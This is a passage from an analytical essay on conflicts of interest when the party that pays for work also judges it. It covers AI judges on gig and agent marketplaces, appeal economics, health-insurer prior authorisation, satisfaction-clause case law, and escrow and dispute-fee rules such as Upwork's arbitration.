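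Overturn rates also depend on what the reviewer stands to lose. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent body, and a loss there hurts the plan's public quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that some insurers may reverse their denials to avoid this. In 2025 large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, but 47% and 43% in two markets without automatic outside review, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). A low overturn rate on a marketplace may therefore mean that the AI judge is accurate or that the reviewer has no reason to disagree with it.

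### Shavell's case for appeals

The example assumed that workers with good work appeal four times as often as the others. The legal economist Steven Shavell used a difference of this kind to explain why appeals exist. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), he argues that people who lose a case often know something about whether the decision was mistaken. If people who were wrongly judged are more likely to appeal, the reviewer hears a small set of cases with many errors in it. Reviewing those cases can cost less than making every first decision more carefully.

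*Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process”* (1996) gives the exact condition under which only the wrongly judged appeal. It is Rc > c > Rn, where c is the cost of appealing, Rc is the expected return from an appeal if the first decision was wrong, and Rn is the expected return if it was right. Take a $100 job and a reviewer who grants 90% of justified appeals and 10% of unjustified ones, so that Rc is $90 and Rn is $10. If an appeal takes $30 worth of the worker's time, only workers whose good work was rejected will appeal. If it takes $5 worth, everyone whose work was rejected will appeal, but a $20 fee would raise the total cost to $25 and deter the unjustified appeals. If it takes $95 worth, nobody will appeal without a subsidy.

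Appeals save money, but how much they save depends on what they are compared with. If each human check in the example costs $20, hearing the 26 appeals costs $520 and recovers $2,250 in losses. Checking all 875 acceptances would cost $17,500 and prevent at most $2,000 in losses. But checking the 99 rejections that nobody appealed would cost $1,980 and recover another $3,375, so the deployer should have a person check every rejection without waiting for an appeal, unless a check costs more than about $34.

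Shavell's argument assumes that people know when they have been wronged, and a worker whose notice reads only "task not completed" may not know. Even people with a weak case may appeal readily. In an experiment on assigning school places, *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) compared two assignment rules under which appeals could succeed partly by chance. Participants used a similar share of their opportunities to appeal under both rules, 75% and 80%, but 16% of appeals succeeded under one rule and 46% under the other. Shavell (2010) reports in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* that about three-quarters of appeals in American courts fail. He adds that appellants don't pay the court's costs or their opponent's, which encourages too many appeals.

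Paid errands are more likely to have the opposite problem. A justified appeal over a $15 job is worth $13.50 at the same reviewer's 90% success rate, and an hour spent gathering evidence could easily cost more than that. A rejection can also threaten a worker's approval rate, but that matters mainly to workers who depend on the site. *Fairness Drift* (2026) found that property tax appeals and the reductions they won rose steeply with the value of the property, though not enough to undo a reform that had made assessments fairer. If paid work follows that pattern, a marketplace's appeal records will reveal more about its expensive jobs than its cheap ones.

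Shavell's 2010 article proposes a partial remedy, a cheap preliminary review that appellants could choose before a full appeal. In his example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. A case with a 25% chance of success isn't worth a full appeal, since the expected benefit is $62,500. If a preliminary review first weeds out most of the hopeless cases, an appeal becomes just worth pursuing.

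Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, raises a different objection. If only the wrongly judged appealed, a reviewer who knew this could overturn every decision without reading the file, and then everybody would appeal. Shavell answers that the rules should forbid reviewers to treat the appeal itself as evidence, but Schwartz doubts that a rational judge would obey. A marketplace could avoid the problem by mixing appeals with other submissions, so that the reviewer can't tell which ones are appeals.

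Appeals may also change how carefully the first judge decides. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of reversal improves decisions, but Chopard and colleagues show that it can make them worse. In their model, a decision-maker suffers a loss H when their mistake stands and a loss z when a higher court reverses it. If appeals reverse a share q of mistakes, the expected loss from a mistake changes from H to (1 − q)H + qz, which is larger only if z is greater than H. Apart from the effect on crime, which the model also includes, a judge who minds a reversal less than an uncorrected mistake will take less care once appeals exist.

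An AI judge has no career that a reversal could harm, so the incentive to avoid reversals depends on what the deployer loses. If a reversal costs the deployer only the fee the worker was already owed, the prospect of appeals gives the deployer little reason to pay for a more accurate judge.

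## When the judge is also the payer

A payer saves the fee whenever its judge rejects a job. On RentAHuman, an agent that orders photographs may also check them, so the side that gains from a rejection decides whether to reject the work. Workers can lose out even if the payer is honest, because a payer that is careful with its money will reject a lot of good work.

### What the payer gains by rejecting

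In the earlier example, a job pays $100, and the work is worth $125 to the payer if it is good and nothing if it is bad. The table shows the payer's gain or loss in dollars from each decision.

| Payer's decision | Good work | Bad work |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and pay | +25 | −100 |
| Reject and return the work | 0 | 0 |
| Reject and keep the work | +125 | 0 |

As before, a payer that counts only its own losses and returns work it rejects should accept when the probability is at least 0.80, while a judge that also counts the worker's lost fee should accept when it is at least 0.44.

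Suppose ten workers each send in a file that has a 70% chance of being good. Paying all ten costs $1,000 and brings in about seven good files worth $875, so the payer does better by rejecting all ten. The workers who did the job properly then lose about $700 in total. Nobody has lied about the files, and the payer may sincerely believe it is only protecting itself against bad work.

The payer's threshold is the price divided by the value of good work, so it rises as the payer's margin shrinks. At a price of $100, the threshold would be 0.50 if good work were worth $200 and 0.95 if it were worth $105. A worker who bargains for a higher price therefore gives the payer a reason to judge more strictly.

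If the payer can keep work it rejects, rejecting it leaves the payer $100 better off than paying, whether the work is good or bad, so no degree of confidence in the work would justify paying. Even if the payer can get only a fifth of the $125 out of rejected good work, it gains the same $25 as it would by paying. Many errands let the client keep the value of rejected work because they produce information. A client who has learned from a photograph that a shop is closed cannot give that knowledge back.

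### What holds payers back

A payer that will need the same worker again has a reason to pay. Rejecting good work and keeping it earns the payer $100 more than paying for it, and each honest job earns the payer $25, so cheating is profitable unless the payer loses more than four future jobs as a result. A magazine with only one reliable photographer in a remote town would lose more than that, while someone who needs a single storefront inspected would lose no future jobs.

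A client's reputation also affects what workers charge. If workers knew that a client wrongly rejected one good job in five, they would have to charge $125 to earn an average of $100, and the client's whole margin would disappear. Clients therefore profit from being known as fair judges, provided workers can see their record. But on RentAHuman, an agent can delete one identity and register another. Workers who receive a rejection without reasons also can't tell whether it was fair, so even their honest warnings about a client may be wrong.

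Amazon Mechanical Turk is a good test of these restraints because its rules provide few others. Its *Participation Agreement* makes clients promise not to reject work "without good cause", but a rejection cancels the payment, and Amazon accepts no responsibility for resolving disputes between clients and workers. The agreement also gives the client ownership of the work as soon as the worker performs it, so a client can reject a set of labelled images, pay nothing and keep using the labels. Amazon won't rule on what counts as good cause, and it is unclear whether workers could enforce the promise another way, because clients and workers each make the agreement with Amazon, not with each other.

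In the study of about a million judged tasks, clients rejected 0.6%, although on the arithmetic above clients with these rights should reject everything. Most tasks pay a few cents or dollars, so cheating saves little, and a client who needs thousands of judgements needs workers to keep coming back. Workers can also warn each other about clients on Turkopticon, a review website built by the researchers Lilly Irani and M. Six Silberman. The low average is the best evidence against the view that paying judges generally cheat, but a few clients reject far more than the average. It is also weaker evidence about AI judges, because software can reject thousands of submissions without anyone having to write to an angry worker. Amazon closed Mechanical Turk to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing users can continue to use it.

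The law should restrain clients who don't care about their reputation, but a lawsuit over a $15 errand costs far more than the errand. The law is a stronger restraint when many workers have the same complaint against one company, or when a single job is large. Under the sale-of-goods law of England and most American states, a buyer who treats rejected goods as its own has accepted them and owes the price, which limits clients' ability to keep rejected work without paying. But online tasks are mostly services, to which that rule may not apply, and terms like Amazon's are written to give the client ownership.

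### How the payer's interest gets into an AI judge

An AI judge has no money of its own at stake, and a model with fixed instructions might well be fairer than a client short of cash. But the payer's interest can still affect its verdicts through the settings, the agent's instructions, or the contract with the company that supplies the judge.

The simplest change is to the threshold. A deployer can raise the pass mark from 70 to 75, tell the model to reject when in doubt, or count "cannot tell" as a fail. Each of these changes could also have an innocent purpose, such as keeping unsafe translations away from patients. The claim that payers make them to save money is an inference from their incentives, and workers can't confirm or refute it because they see only the verdict.

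The agent's goal may have the same effect even if nobody changes the pass mark. Suppose a customer tells an agent to get product photographs and spend as little as possible. If the agent both judges the pictures and manages the budget, disputing good pictures is one way to meet that goal. This too is an inference when applied to AI agents that pay for errands. A deployer could reduce the risk by having a separate model judge the work, one that has access to the acceptance criteria and the files but not the price or the remaining budget.

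There is better evidence that goals of this kind affect people who work alongside an algorithm. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, describes internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the care-prediction model nH Predict. According to the documents, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the model projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, so the model's prediction worked much like a decision.

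**A vendor paid by savings.** Payment by savings is the best documented of the three because the US government has published the terms. In January 2026 it launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in six states. Private companies use AI and other technology to check requests for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and nerve-stimulator implants, under traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. According to the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency in charge of Medicare, the companies receive a share of the savings when they refuse a request that fails Medicare's criteria. To calculate the payment, CMS starts from the average Medicare spending on that treatment in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the quality of the company's decisions.

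CMS has attached safeguards to these payments. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense, and the company earns at most one payment per patient for a given treatment. It gets nothing for a refusal that a resubmission or an appeal reverses, and CMS can take back money it has already paid. CMS also audits the decisions, and if a company makes too many mistakes, CMS can cut its payments or expel it.

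Taking the money back after a successful challenge weakens the company's incentive to refuse wrongly but can't remove it. Suppose, for illustration, that a refusal earns the company $50 and doctors reverse 20% of wrong refusals. A wrong refusal then earns $40 on average, while a correct approval earns nothing. Audits, clinicians' time and resubmissions would have to cost the company more than $40 per wrong refusal before correct approvals paid better. CMS's penalties may well be large enough, but their strength depends heavily on audits, because only audits catch the wrong refusals that nobody challenges.

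Since 6 April 2026, the companies may approve some of the billing codes in a request and refuse others, and they can also earn money from these partial refusals, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide*. For a patient, this is better than losing the whole treatment over one code. A marketplace that allowed partial acceptance would give its workers the same benefit, but it would also give a vendor whose pay depends on savings more chances to refuse something.

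A fall in spending would not show that the companies judge well. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF expects a modest effect in the first year, partly because most of the growth in spending on these treatments comes from the rising price of skin substitutes, and checking requests does not change that price. CMS separately changed how it pays for skin substitutes and expects the change to cut spending on them by nearly 90% in 2026. To learn whether paying the companies based on savings leads to wrong refusals, somebody would have to recheck a sample of their refusals and approvals and compare the results with those of reviewers paid a flat fee.

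### Contracts that let the buyer decide

Long before AI, courts dealt with contracts that made the buyer both judge and payer, by requiring payment only if the buyer was satisfied. Such a promise can look empty, since the buyer can always claim to be dissatisfied. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer agreed to buy land for a shopping centre on condition that he obtained satisfactory leases. The seller backed out and argued that the developer had never really promised anything. The California Supreme Court held that he had, because he was obliged to judge the leases in good faith.

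The court described two tests. If the contract concerns commercial quality or whether a machine works, the test is whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. If it concerns taste or personal judgement, the test is good faith, and the buyer may refuse for reasons that others find silly as long as the dissatisfaction is genuine. The court applied the good-faith test to the leases because a developer has to weigh too many things at once for anyone to define a reasonable decision.

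*Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983) shows how much the choice of test matters. Morin put up aluminium walls for an extension to a General Motors factory in Indiana. The contract gave General Motors the final say on whether the work was acceptable and on "artistic effect". Its representative looked at the walls from an angle in bright sunlight, decided that the finish was uneven and rejected them. Baystone, the main contractor, had another firm replace the walls and refused to pay Morin the remaining $23,000.

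Morin won, and the federal appeals court upheld the award. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that factories are not usually meant to be beautiful, and that the contract had specified a cheap, unpainted finish that is rarely uniform. He doubted that Morin had meant to let its fee depend on someone's taste. The court therefore asked whether a reasonable buyer would have accepted the walls, even though the contract seemed to leave the decision entirely to General Motors.

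In the photography job, a reasonable-person test would suit the file size and probably the white background, since product photographs have a commercial purpose. If the order had asked for a portrait that the client loved, good faith would be the more likely test. Under the reasonable-person test, it matters little that an AI did the judging, because the court looks at the work. Good faith is harder to apply, because a model's verdict is not a person's honest dissatisfaction. A court would presumably ask instead whether the deployer set up the AI judge to assess the work or to avoid paying. The most important evidence would then be the prompt, the pass mark and any changes to them, all of which the payer holds.

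**The architect who certifies the work.** Building contracts have long used a judge who is hired by the payer but supposed to be fair to both sides. The client pays an architect, the architect certifies the value of the work the builder has properly done, and the client owes the builder that amount. In *Sutcliffe v. Thackrah* (1974), architects had certified payments that covered defective work on a house. The builder became insolvent, so the client couldn't recover the money from him and sued the architects for negligence. They replied that they were acting like arbitrators when they certified the payments, and arbitrators are immune from such claims.

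The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the immunity. An arbitrator decides a dispute that two parties have brought to them, but an architect issuing a routine certificate is working for the client, even though the contract requires fairness to the builder. An AI judge that checks each submission as it arrives is much like the architect. Calling it neutral would not make it an arbitrator or free its supplier from responsibility for careless work.

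Builders who were underpaid have had less success suing the certifier than the client in *Sutcliffe*, who had overpaid. In *Pacific Associates v. Baxter*, the Court of Appeal held that an engineer on a dredging project in Dubai owed no duty of care to the contractor whose claims he had rejected, partly because the contractor could take the client to arbitration. Such a certifier risks a lawsuit for approving too much, but the client has to deal with the consequences if the certifier approves too little. A vendor that supplies an AI judge to payers faces similar pressure, since its customers can sue it or leave, while the workers it rejects have no contract with it.

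Architects have professional bodies, and a record of unfair certificates could damage their careers and their reputation among builders. An AI vendor could have a similar incentive to be fair if marketplaces published its error rates and let workers' representatives help choose the AI judge.

### Platforms that pay people to train AI

AI companies hire large numbers of people to write test questions and to rate and correct chatbots' answers. They often hire through platforms such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, which Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes as labour middlemen. Specialists can earn more than $150 an hour. The AI company pays the platform, which pays the workers. The platform or the project's own reviewers decide whose work is accepted.

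The most detailed investigation, AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, concentrates on Outlier, which is owned by Scale AI. Its reporters contacted more than 200 workers on four continents and interviewed over 50, from Outlier and its competitors. Some projects were timed. The pay rate fell after the allotted time, and workers who had not finished by the end of the overtime got nothing. One American teacher spent two hours reworking a document after the system flagged two problems in it. The teacher fixed one but could not work out what the other was, and faced getting no pay when time ran out.

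In effect, an automated check decided that payment, although nobody formally rejected the document. The check gave too little detail for the worker to correct the fault, and the time limit made acceptance depend on something unrelated to quality. If the document was useful once the worker had fixed the first problem, the platform was in nearly the same position as if it had rejected the work and kept it. The worker in North Carolina who told the reporters that "the whole thing I worked on was scrapped" describes a less profitable outcome for the platform, because it lost the work too.

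A platform can save more money by removing a worker than by rejecting a task. A worker in India spent about five hours a day for three days comparing chatbots' answers and had earned roughly $20 to $30. While the worker waited for the money, Outlier emailed the worker alleging a policy breach and suspended the account. The worker asked why, got no proper response and was never paid. A platform that cancels unpaid earnings when it suspends a worker keeps everything the worker has earned since the last payout. Whatever the reason for the suspension, the platform gains more from it when payouts are further apart.

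Outlier replied to the reporters' accusations of wage theft but did not answer their specific questions. Its general manager, Xiaote Zhu, says that tens of thousands of contributors earned hundreds of millions of dollars on the platform in a year, and its terms don't guarantee work. Former workers have sued Scale AI in California, and one alleges that he was offered $25 an hour and received only part of it. These are allegations, and interviews can't establish how often the platform withholds pay, though they do show how it happens. Workers on different continents gave matching accounts of losing pay when the overtime ran out.

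The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Median pay was $15 an hour. The survey covers people who work for many contractors and does not count rejected tasks. But workers who are rushed and doing unfamiliar tasks will produce more bad work, and where the platform pays only for accepted work, they lose pay because of conditions that the payer chose.

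The usual restraints on a judge who also pays are weak at Outlier. The platform gives clients and projects code names such as Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics, so workers often don't know whose work they are doing. Confidentiality agreements limit what they can tell each other. Outlier can also replace workers easily. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) puts its workforce at 900,000. The article also reports complaints by Noyb, a European digital rights organisation, about how Outlier tracks these workers. The complaints concern surveillance, not pay, but the platform holds the tracking records, which could matter in a dispute over whether somebody did the work.

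AI companies have a good reason to check this work strictly. They pay for human judgement, and chatbot output secretly submitted in its place may damage the model trained on it. The loss from accepting such work can be much greater than the fee, so even a judge who cares equally about both sides should set a higher bar for accepting work. A high rate of removals therefore doesn't prove that a payer is cheating its workers.

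According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by 404 Media, OpenAI's projects have dropped several contractors for using AI. Human reviewers look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and unusually fast work. Their instructions forbid them to use AI detectors, which the document describes as unreliable, or any other AI. Reviewers also must not tell the suspected person why they suspect AI, since cheats would learn what to hide.

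That rule probably catches more cheats, but it also keeps an honest fast worker from offering the obvious evidence, such as drafts or a record of how long similar tasks took. The secrecy benefits the payer and harms workers who are wrongly suspected. A reviewer could reduce the conflict by giving the full reasons to a second reviewer who has no stake in the project's budget, without publishing the signs that reviewers look for.

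### Health insurers

Health insurance is the best-measured case of a payer judging claims on its own money, but an insurer differs from a client. It often decides before treatment, so a refusal may prevent the service instead of leaving finished work unpaid. The patient has already paid for the insurance, and the insurer, unlike the client, doesn't receive work worth $125. If the insurer considered only the immediate bill, a wrong refusal would cost it nothing and its threshold would be 1, stricter even than the 0.80 of a client who returns rejected work.

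But regulation limits insurers' freedom to refuse. Medicare Advantage insurers must apply the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, report their refusals and send any denial they uphold to an independent reviewer. A freelancer's client usually writes the criteria, publishes nothing and faces no automatic review. Patients also tend to have a doctor who can argue their case. Insurance figures therefore come from payers that have a stronger reason to refuse than most clients do, but face more scrutiny when they refuse.

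According to KFF, these insurers decided 52.8 million requests for advance approval in 2024 and refused 4.1 million (7.7%) at least partly. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 80.7% of those at least partly. The insurers therefore reversed about 380,000 refusals, or 9% of the total, while some 3.6 million were never appealed. In KFF's newest figures, for 2025, insurers refused 12% of standard requests and 10% of urgent ones, and reversed 67% of the appealed standard refusals. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2024, because they cover only the largest insurers and weight each company by its number of members.

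The insurer with the highest refusal rate isn't necessarily the stingiest, because insurers receive different numbers of requests per member. In 2024 UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests and Elevance only 4.2%, but UnitedHealth received one request per member and Elevance three. UnitedHealth, Elevance and Humana each refused about 13 requests per 100 members. Centene, which had many requests and a high refusal rate, refused nearly 36. Similarly, a marketplace client who lists every small step as a separate task could report a low rejection rate while withholding as much money as other clients.

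Traditional Medicare refused 22.9% of the requests it checked in the 2024 fiscal year, about three times the rate of the private insurers, even though it has no shareholders. It checks very few treatments, chosen largely because people had overused them, so one would expect more of those requests to be bad. A payer's rejection rate is therefore not a reliable guide to its motives. Reversal rates are also hard to interpret. In 2025 Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed refusals and Kaiser Permanente 40%. That could mean that Centene refuses more good requests, that Kaiser is more reluctant to admit mistakes, or that their members appeal different kinds of refusals.

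A better way to detect a conflict of interest is to ask what changed when the payer adopted a new judge and what the payer expected to gain. The lawsuit over nH Predict now involves both questions. Patients allege that UnitedHealth used the model in place of doctors to end coverage for care after a hospital stay. Medicare law displaced most of their claims, but the claims for breach of contract and breach of the accompanying duty of good faith survived. The patients say an algorithm made the decisions that UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make.

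UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility and what help they will need afterwards. About 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but not refuse it. Only the roughly 122 medical directors, all doctors, can refuse it, and the company says they do so without relying on the model. Letting junior staff approve but not refuse is a sensible protection against a payer's bias. A marketplace could copy it by letting its AI judge accept work but leaving rejections to a person.

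The same document describes a less direct influence. Coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs care, although they remain responsible for the schedule. At each review, a coordinator either extends the cover or refers the case to a doctor, who may end it. If using the model leads to earlier reviews, it could therefore lead to earlier refusals, even though doctors make those decisions. The court has not yet settled whether this happened.

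In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over evidence about its incentives. This includes documents on the savings it projected from post-hospital care when it bought naviHealth, on how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the people who made recommendations, and on the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI review board. The company does not have to disclose the model's source code, data or rules. This is a reasonable choice for a claim that a payer's interest affected its decisions, because projected savings and staff bonuses are likely to be better evidence of a system's purpose than its code. A worker with a similar complaint against a marketplace would want the same kinds of records.

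The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The model may have contributed to the increase, but naviHealth also brought new staff and procedures, and the increase doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. The court therefore allowed the patients to see records from 2017 onwards so that they can compare the company's practices before and after the change.

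Besides the care they missed, the patients in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) claim the extra that members paid for their insurance because they expected the company to keep its promises. On this theory, members were paying partly for doctors to make the decisions, so even a member whose claims were all approved received less than they had paid for. Workers could try a similar argument against a marketplace that charged them a fee and promised human review but let an AI make the decisions.

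An answer is still some way off, because the case need not be ready for trial until about 6 December 2027. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set that date and gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the suit, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022, and the patients filed in November 2023.

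## Who holds the money while a dispute runs

When a payer and a worker disagree about a job, somebody has to hold the money until they settle the dispute. If one side holds it, that side can wait, while the other has to start the dispute, often pay for it, and manage without the money in the meantime. On small jobs, this alone often decides who ends up with the money.

### One dispute under four rules

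Suppose a photographer submits product pictures for a $100 job. The payer's AI judge rejects them because the backgrounds aren't white enough, though a human reviewer would have accepted them. The contract's default rule then determines where the money goes if nobody does anything.

| Default rule | Who has to act | Who waits without the money | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer keeps the money until satisfied | Worker | Worker | Payer keeps it |
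| Escrow, released only on approval | Worker | Both | It stays in escrow |
| Escrow with automatic release | Payer, before a deadline | Both | Worker receives it |
| Payment first, argument later | Payer | Payer | Worker keeps it |

If the payer keeps the money until it is satisfied, the photographer has to complain and perhaps sue. The payer loses nothing by ignoring the complaint. It can also offer $60 to settle, and a photographer with rent due may accept despite having a good case.

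If the $100 is in escrow and only the payer's approval releases it, the payer can't spend the money either, and the photographer at least knows that it exists. But the payer can leave it there by doing nothing, so the photographer needs somebody who can overrule the payer.

Automatic release protects workers from clients who forget or disappear, but it doesn't help this photographer, because the AI judge has objected. Software can object within seconds, so an AI judge will rarely miss a deadline that a busy person might. Automatic release can restrain an AI payer only if objecting requires more than meeting the deadline, such as detailed reasons, a fee or a person's signature.

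If the payer pays on delivery and disputes the work afterwards, the photographer already has the $100, and the payer has to persuade a reviewer to order a refund. In this case the payer would fail. If the files had been blank, the payer would have won but would still have had to recover $100 from a stranger.

### When a dispute is worth the fee

Suppose the loser of a dispute pays a fee *f*, and the price of the job is *p*. A worker who contests a rejection gains *p* by winning and loses *f* by losing. If the chance of winning is *q*, the worker gains on average when *q* × *p* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *f*, which rearranges to:

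*q* > *f* / (*p* + *f*)

With a $20 fee, a worker needs more than a 17% chance of winning to expect a gain from contesting a $100 job, and more than an 80% chance for a $5 job. If preparing the complaint also takes $5 worth of the worker's time, these thresholds rise to 21% and 100%, so nobody would contest the $5 job for the money alone.

The same formula applies when the payer has to bring the dispute. On a $5 job with automatic release, the payer gains by objecting only if its chance of winning is above 80%. If a reviewer is equally likely to favour either side of a $5 dispute, whoever has to start it will give up, so the default rule decides the case without a review. The payer keeps the money if the worker has to start the dispute, and the worker gets it if the payer has to.

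Small jobs therefore need free review or automatic release. Free review doesn't have to cost a marketplace much. In the earlier example of 1,000 submissions, hearing every appeal cost 52 cents a submission. More workers would appeal if appeals were free, so the cost would be higher, but the marketplace could recover it through a small charge on every job.

### Upwork's two defaults

Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, uses automatic release for fixed-price work. The client deposits the money for each milestone, an agreed part of the project, before the freelancer starts on it. Submitting the work through the site's payment button starts a 14-day countdown to automatic payment. A freelancer who starts on a milestone before the client has funded it, or delivers the files some other way, can lose this protection.

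If the client disputes the work, Upwork first offers free help reaching an agreement. If that fails, Upwork gives both sides seven days to agree to arbitration and pay for it. If both do, an outside company called Brief makes a binding decision. If only one side pays, that side receives the money in escrow. If neither pays, the client receives it.

The default outcome thus changes partway through the process. If the client says nothing after the files arrive, the freelancer gets the money. But if the client objects in time and rejects every compromise, the client gets the money back once the free help has failed, unless the freelancer pays for arbitration. Freelancers also face deadlines. Upwork's *2020 Terms of Service Updates* (2020) gave them seven days to approve or dispute a client's cancellation.

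The two sides usually split the arbitration fee evenly, and Upwork contributes on contracts above $20,000. Upwork emails them the amount. Posts on its forum show past fees. One freelancer, Chanika D (2020), asked how anyone could pay $291 over a dispute worth less than $100. Another, Mohamed Amine B (2021), wanted $100 of an unpaid milestone, and the client would agree to only $50. Both sides asked for arbitration, which the freelancer had assumed was free, and then learned that each would owe $291 to settle a $50 difference.

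At that price, arbitration made no sense for either side. If the winner doesn't get the fee back, a freelancer certain to win $100 would still lose $191 by going to arbitration.

In 2021 Upwork told a freelancer in Chanika D's thread that if only one side paid the fee, that side received the escrow and a refund of its fee. A client who cares only about the money has no reason to spend $291 defending $100, so a freelancer who pays should usually win by default. Two freelancers in the thread won this way, although one was still waiting for the refund.

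Paying the arbitration fee is risky because some clients will also pay, out of anger or principle. Suppose the fee is $291, a freelancer in a $100 dispute has a 90% chance of persuading the arbitrator, and neither side gets its fee back once both have paid. Paying is worthwhile only if the chance that the client won't pay is above about two-thirds, and the freelancer needs to have $291 to spare. A rule that gives the money to whichever side pays for arbitration therefore favors people who have savings and are willing to risk them, regardless of the quality of the work.

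### Terms written for AI agents

Small marketplaces for AI agents have written their own dispute terms. These terms are useful drafting examples, but they aren't evidence of how disputes turn out in practice.

On KlawWorker, AI agents hire people, and the agent's approval releases the payment from escrow. KlawWorker's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) require the agent to review work fairly within 72 hours and to approve it if it meets the stated requirements. If the agent rejects the work, the worker can ask the marketplace's staff for a human review. The staff examine the requirements, the submission and the messages between the two sides, and can then pay the worker, return the money or split it.

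This is a valuable promise, and the terms mention no fee for the review. But the worker has a right to review only after a rejection, and the terms set no consequence for an agent that misses the 72-hour limit. If the agent crashes before deciding, the worker has neither the payment nor a rejection to contest. The terms could close this gap with one more sentence that releases the escrow to the worker if the agent doesn't decide in time.

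Abba Baba handles payments between agents that sell each other services. According to its *Terms Summary (Plain Language)* (2026), an AI system decides any dispute without human involvement, and nobody can appeal. A buyer has one hour after delivery to object, and otherwise the delivery counts as accepted. Filing is free apart from a blockchain charge of roughly 10 to 50 cents. When Abba Baba published the summary in February 2026, the service was running on a test network with tokens that had no real value.

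Cheap filing solves the fee problem. Even if the loser paid 50 cents, a party to a $5 dispute would need only a 9% chance of winning for filing to be worthwhile. The trouble is that the AI considers both sides' reputation scores along with the agreed criteria and the proof of delivery, and a seller who loses a dispute loses three points. Without an appeal, a wrong ruling leaves the seller with a lower score, which may count against them in the next dispute.

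The one-hour limit may suit two programs, but a human buyer who is asleep would miss it. A marketplace that mixes people and agents could give software an hour and people several days.

### Bonds on both sides

An AI payer that can object for free has little reason to hold back. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, which three Google DeepMind researchers published in February 2026, would make objecting cost something. In its design, both sides of a dispute put money at risk:

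1. Before the work starts, the parties agree on how to verify the result. The payment goes into escrow, and the worker adds a stake.
2. The worker submits the result, which counts as successful unless the payer challenges it within a set period.
3. To challenge it, the payer posts a bond that matches the worker's stake.
4. Software tries to resolve the dispute, as it might by rerunning an agreed test.
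5. If the software can't resolve it, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides.
6. A smart contract, a program that holds and moves money under fixed rules, releases or confiscates the funds according to the ruling.

If somebody discovers an error after the challenge period, the worker keeps the money but loses reputation. The proposal describes no bond or panel for this step, so a payer could damage a worker's record without risking anything. The proposal also lists false reports of failure among the attacks a market should expect.

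They don't say how large the bonds should be. Suppose the loser forfeits the bond. On a $100 job, a $20 bond works like the $20 fee above and would hardly discourage the payer, who gains on average by challenging whenever the chance of winning is better than 17%. A $100 bond raises that threshold to 50%.

In the earlier example, a judge that counted both sides' losses would reject work only if it was more than 56% likely to be bad, so 56% is a natural target for the payer's threshold. A $125 bond achieves this if the panel makes no mistakes.

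But if the bonds have to match, the worker must also put up $125 before earning $100. Many people who run errands for money couldn't afford that, and without the stake they couldn't take the job or contest a rejection. Even with a $20 stake on each job, a worker who finishes one job a day has $280 tied up at any time if the challenge period is 14 days.

The two bonds don't have to match. A marketplace could require one only from the payer, to discourage challenges, and rely on the worker's unpaid fee to discourage bad work. It could also lend workers the money for their bonds. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns of a related danger, that safety may become a "luxury good" if careful verification is expensive, and calls for a minimum level of reliability for everyone. It also accepts that short, routine tasks may skip the whole procedure when it would cost more than the task is worth. Many $15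 errands would fall into that group.

### Pay now, argue later in British construction

The UK has tested a pay-first rule on a large scale. Since 1998, either side of a construction contract has been able to take a dispute to an adjudicator, usually a surveyor, engineer or lawyer, for a quick interim decision. The adjudicator has 28 days, plus another 14 if the side that brought the case agrees, or longer if both sides agree. The loser must comply with the decision but can reopen the dispute in court or arbitration. A client ordered to pay £200,000 must therefore pay it even if it plans to challenge the decision.

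Nazzini and Godhe (2024), in *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, report that ten bodies that appoint adjudicators received 2,264 cases between May 2023 and April 2024, the most since the system began. The Adjudication Society, a membership body that worked with them on the report, still listed it as the latest in autumn 2026. Nazzini and Godhe also surveyed 166 people who work on these disputes. Asked how long a case typically took, 16% said no more than 28 days, 48% said 29 to 42 days, and most of the rest said 43 to 75 days.

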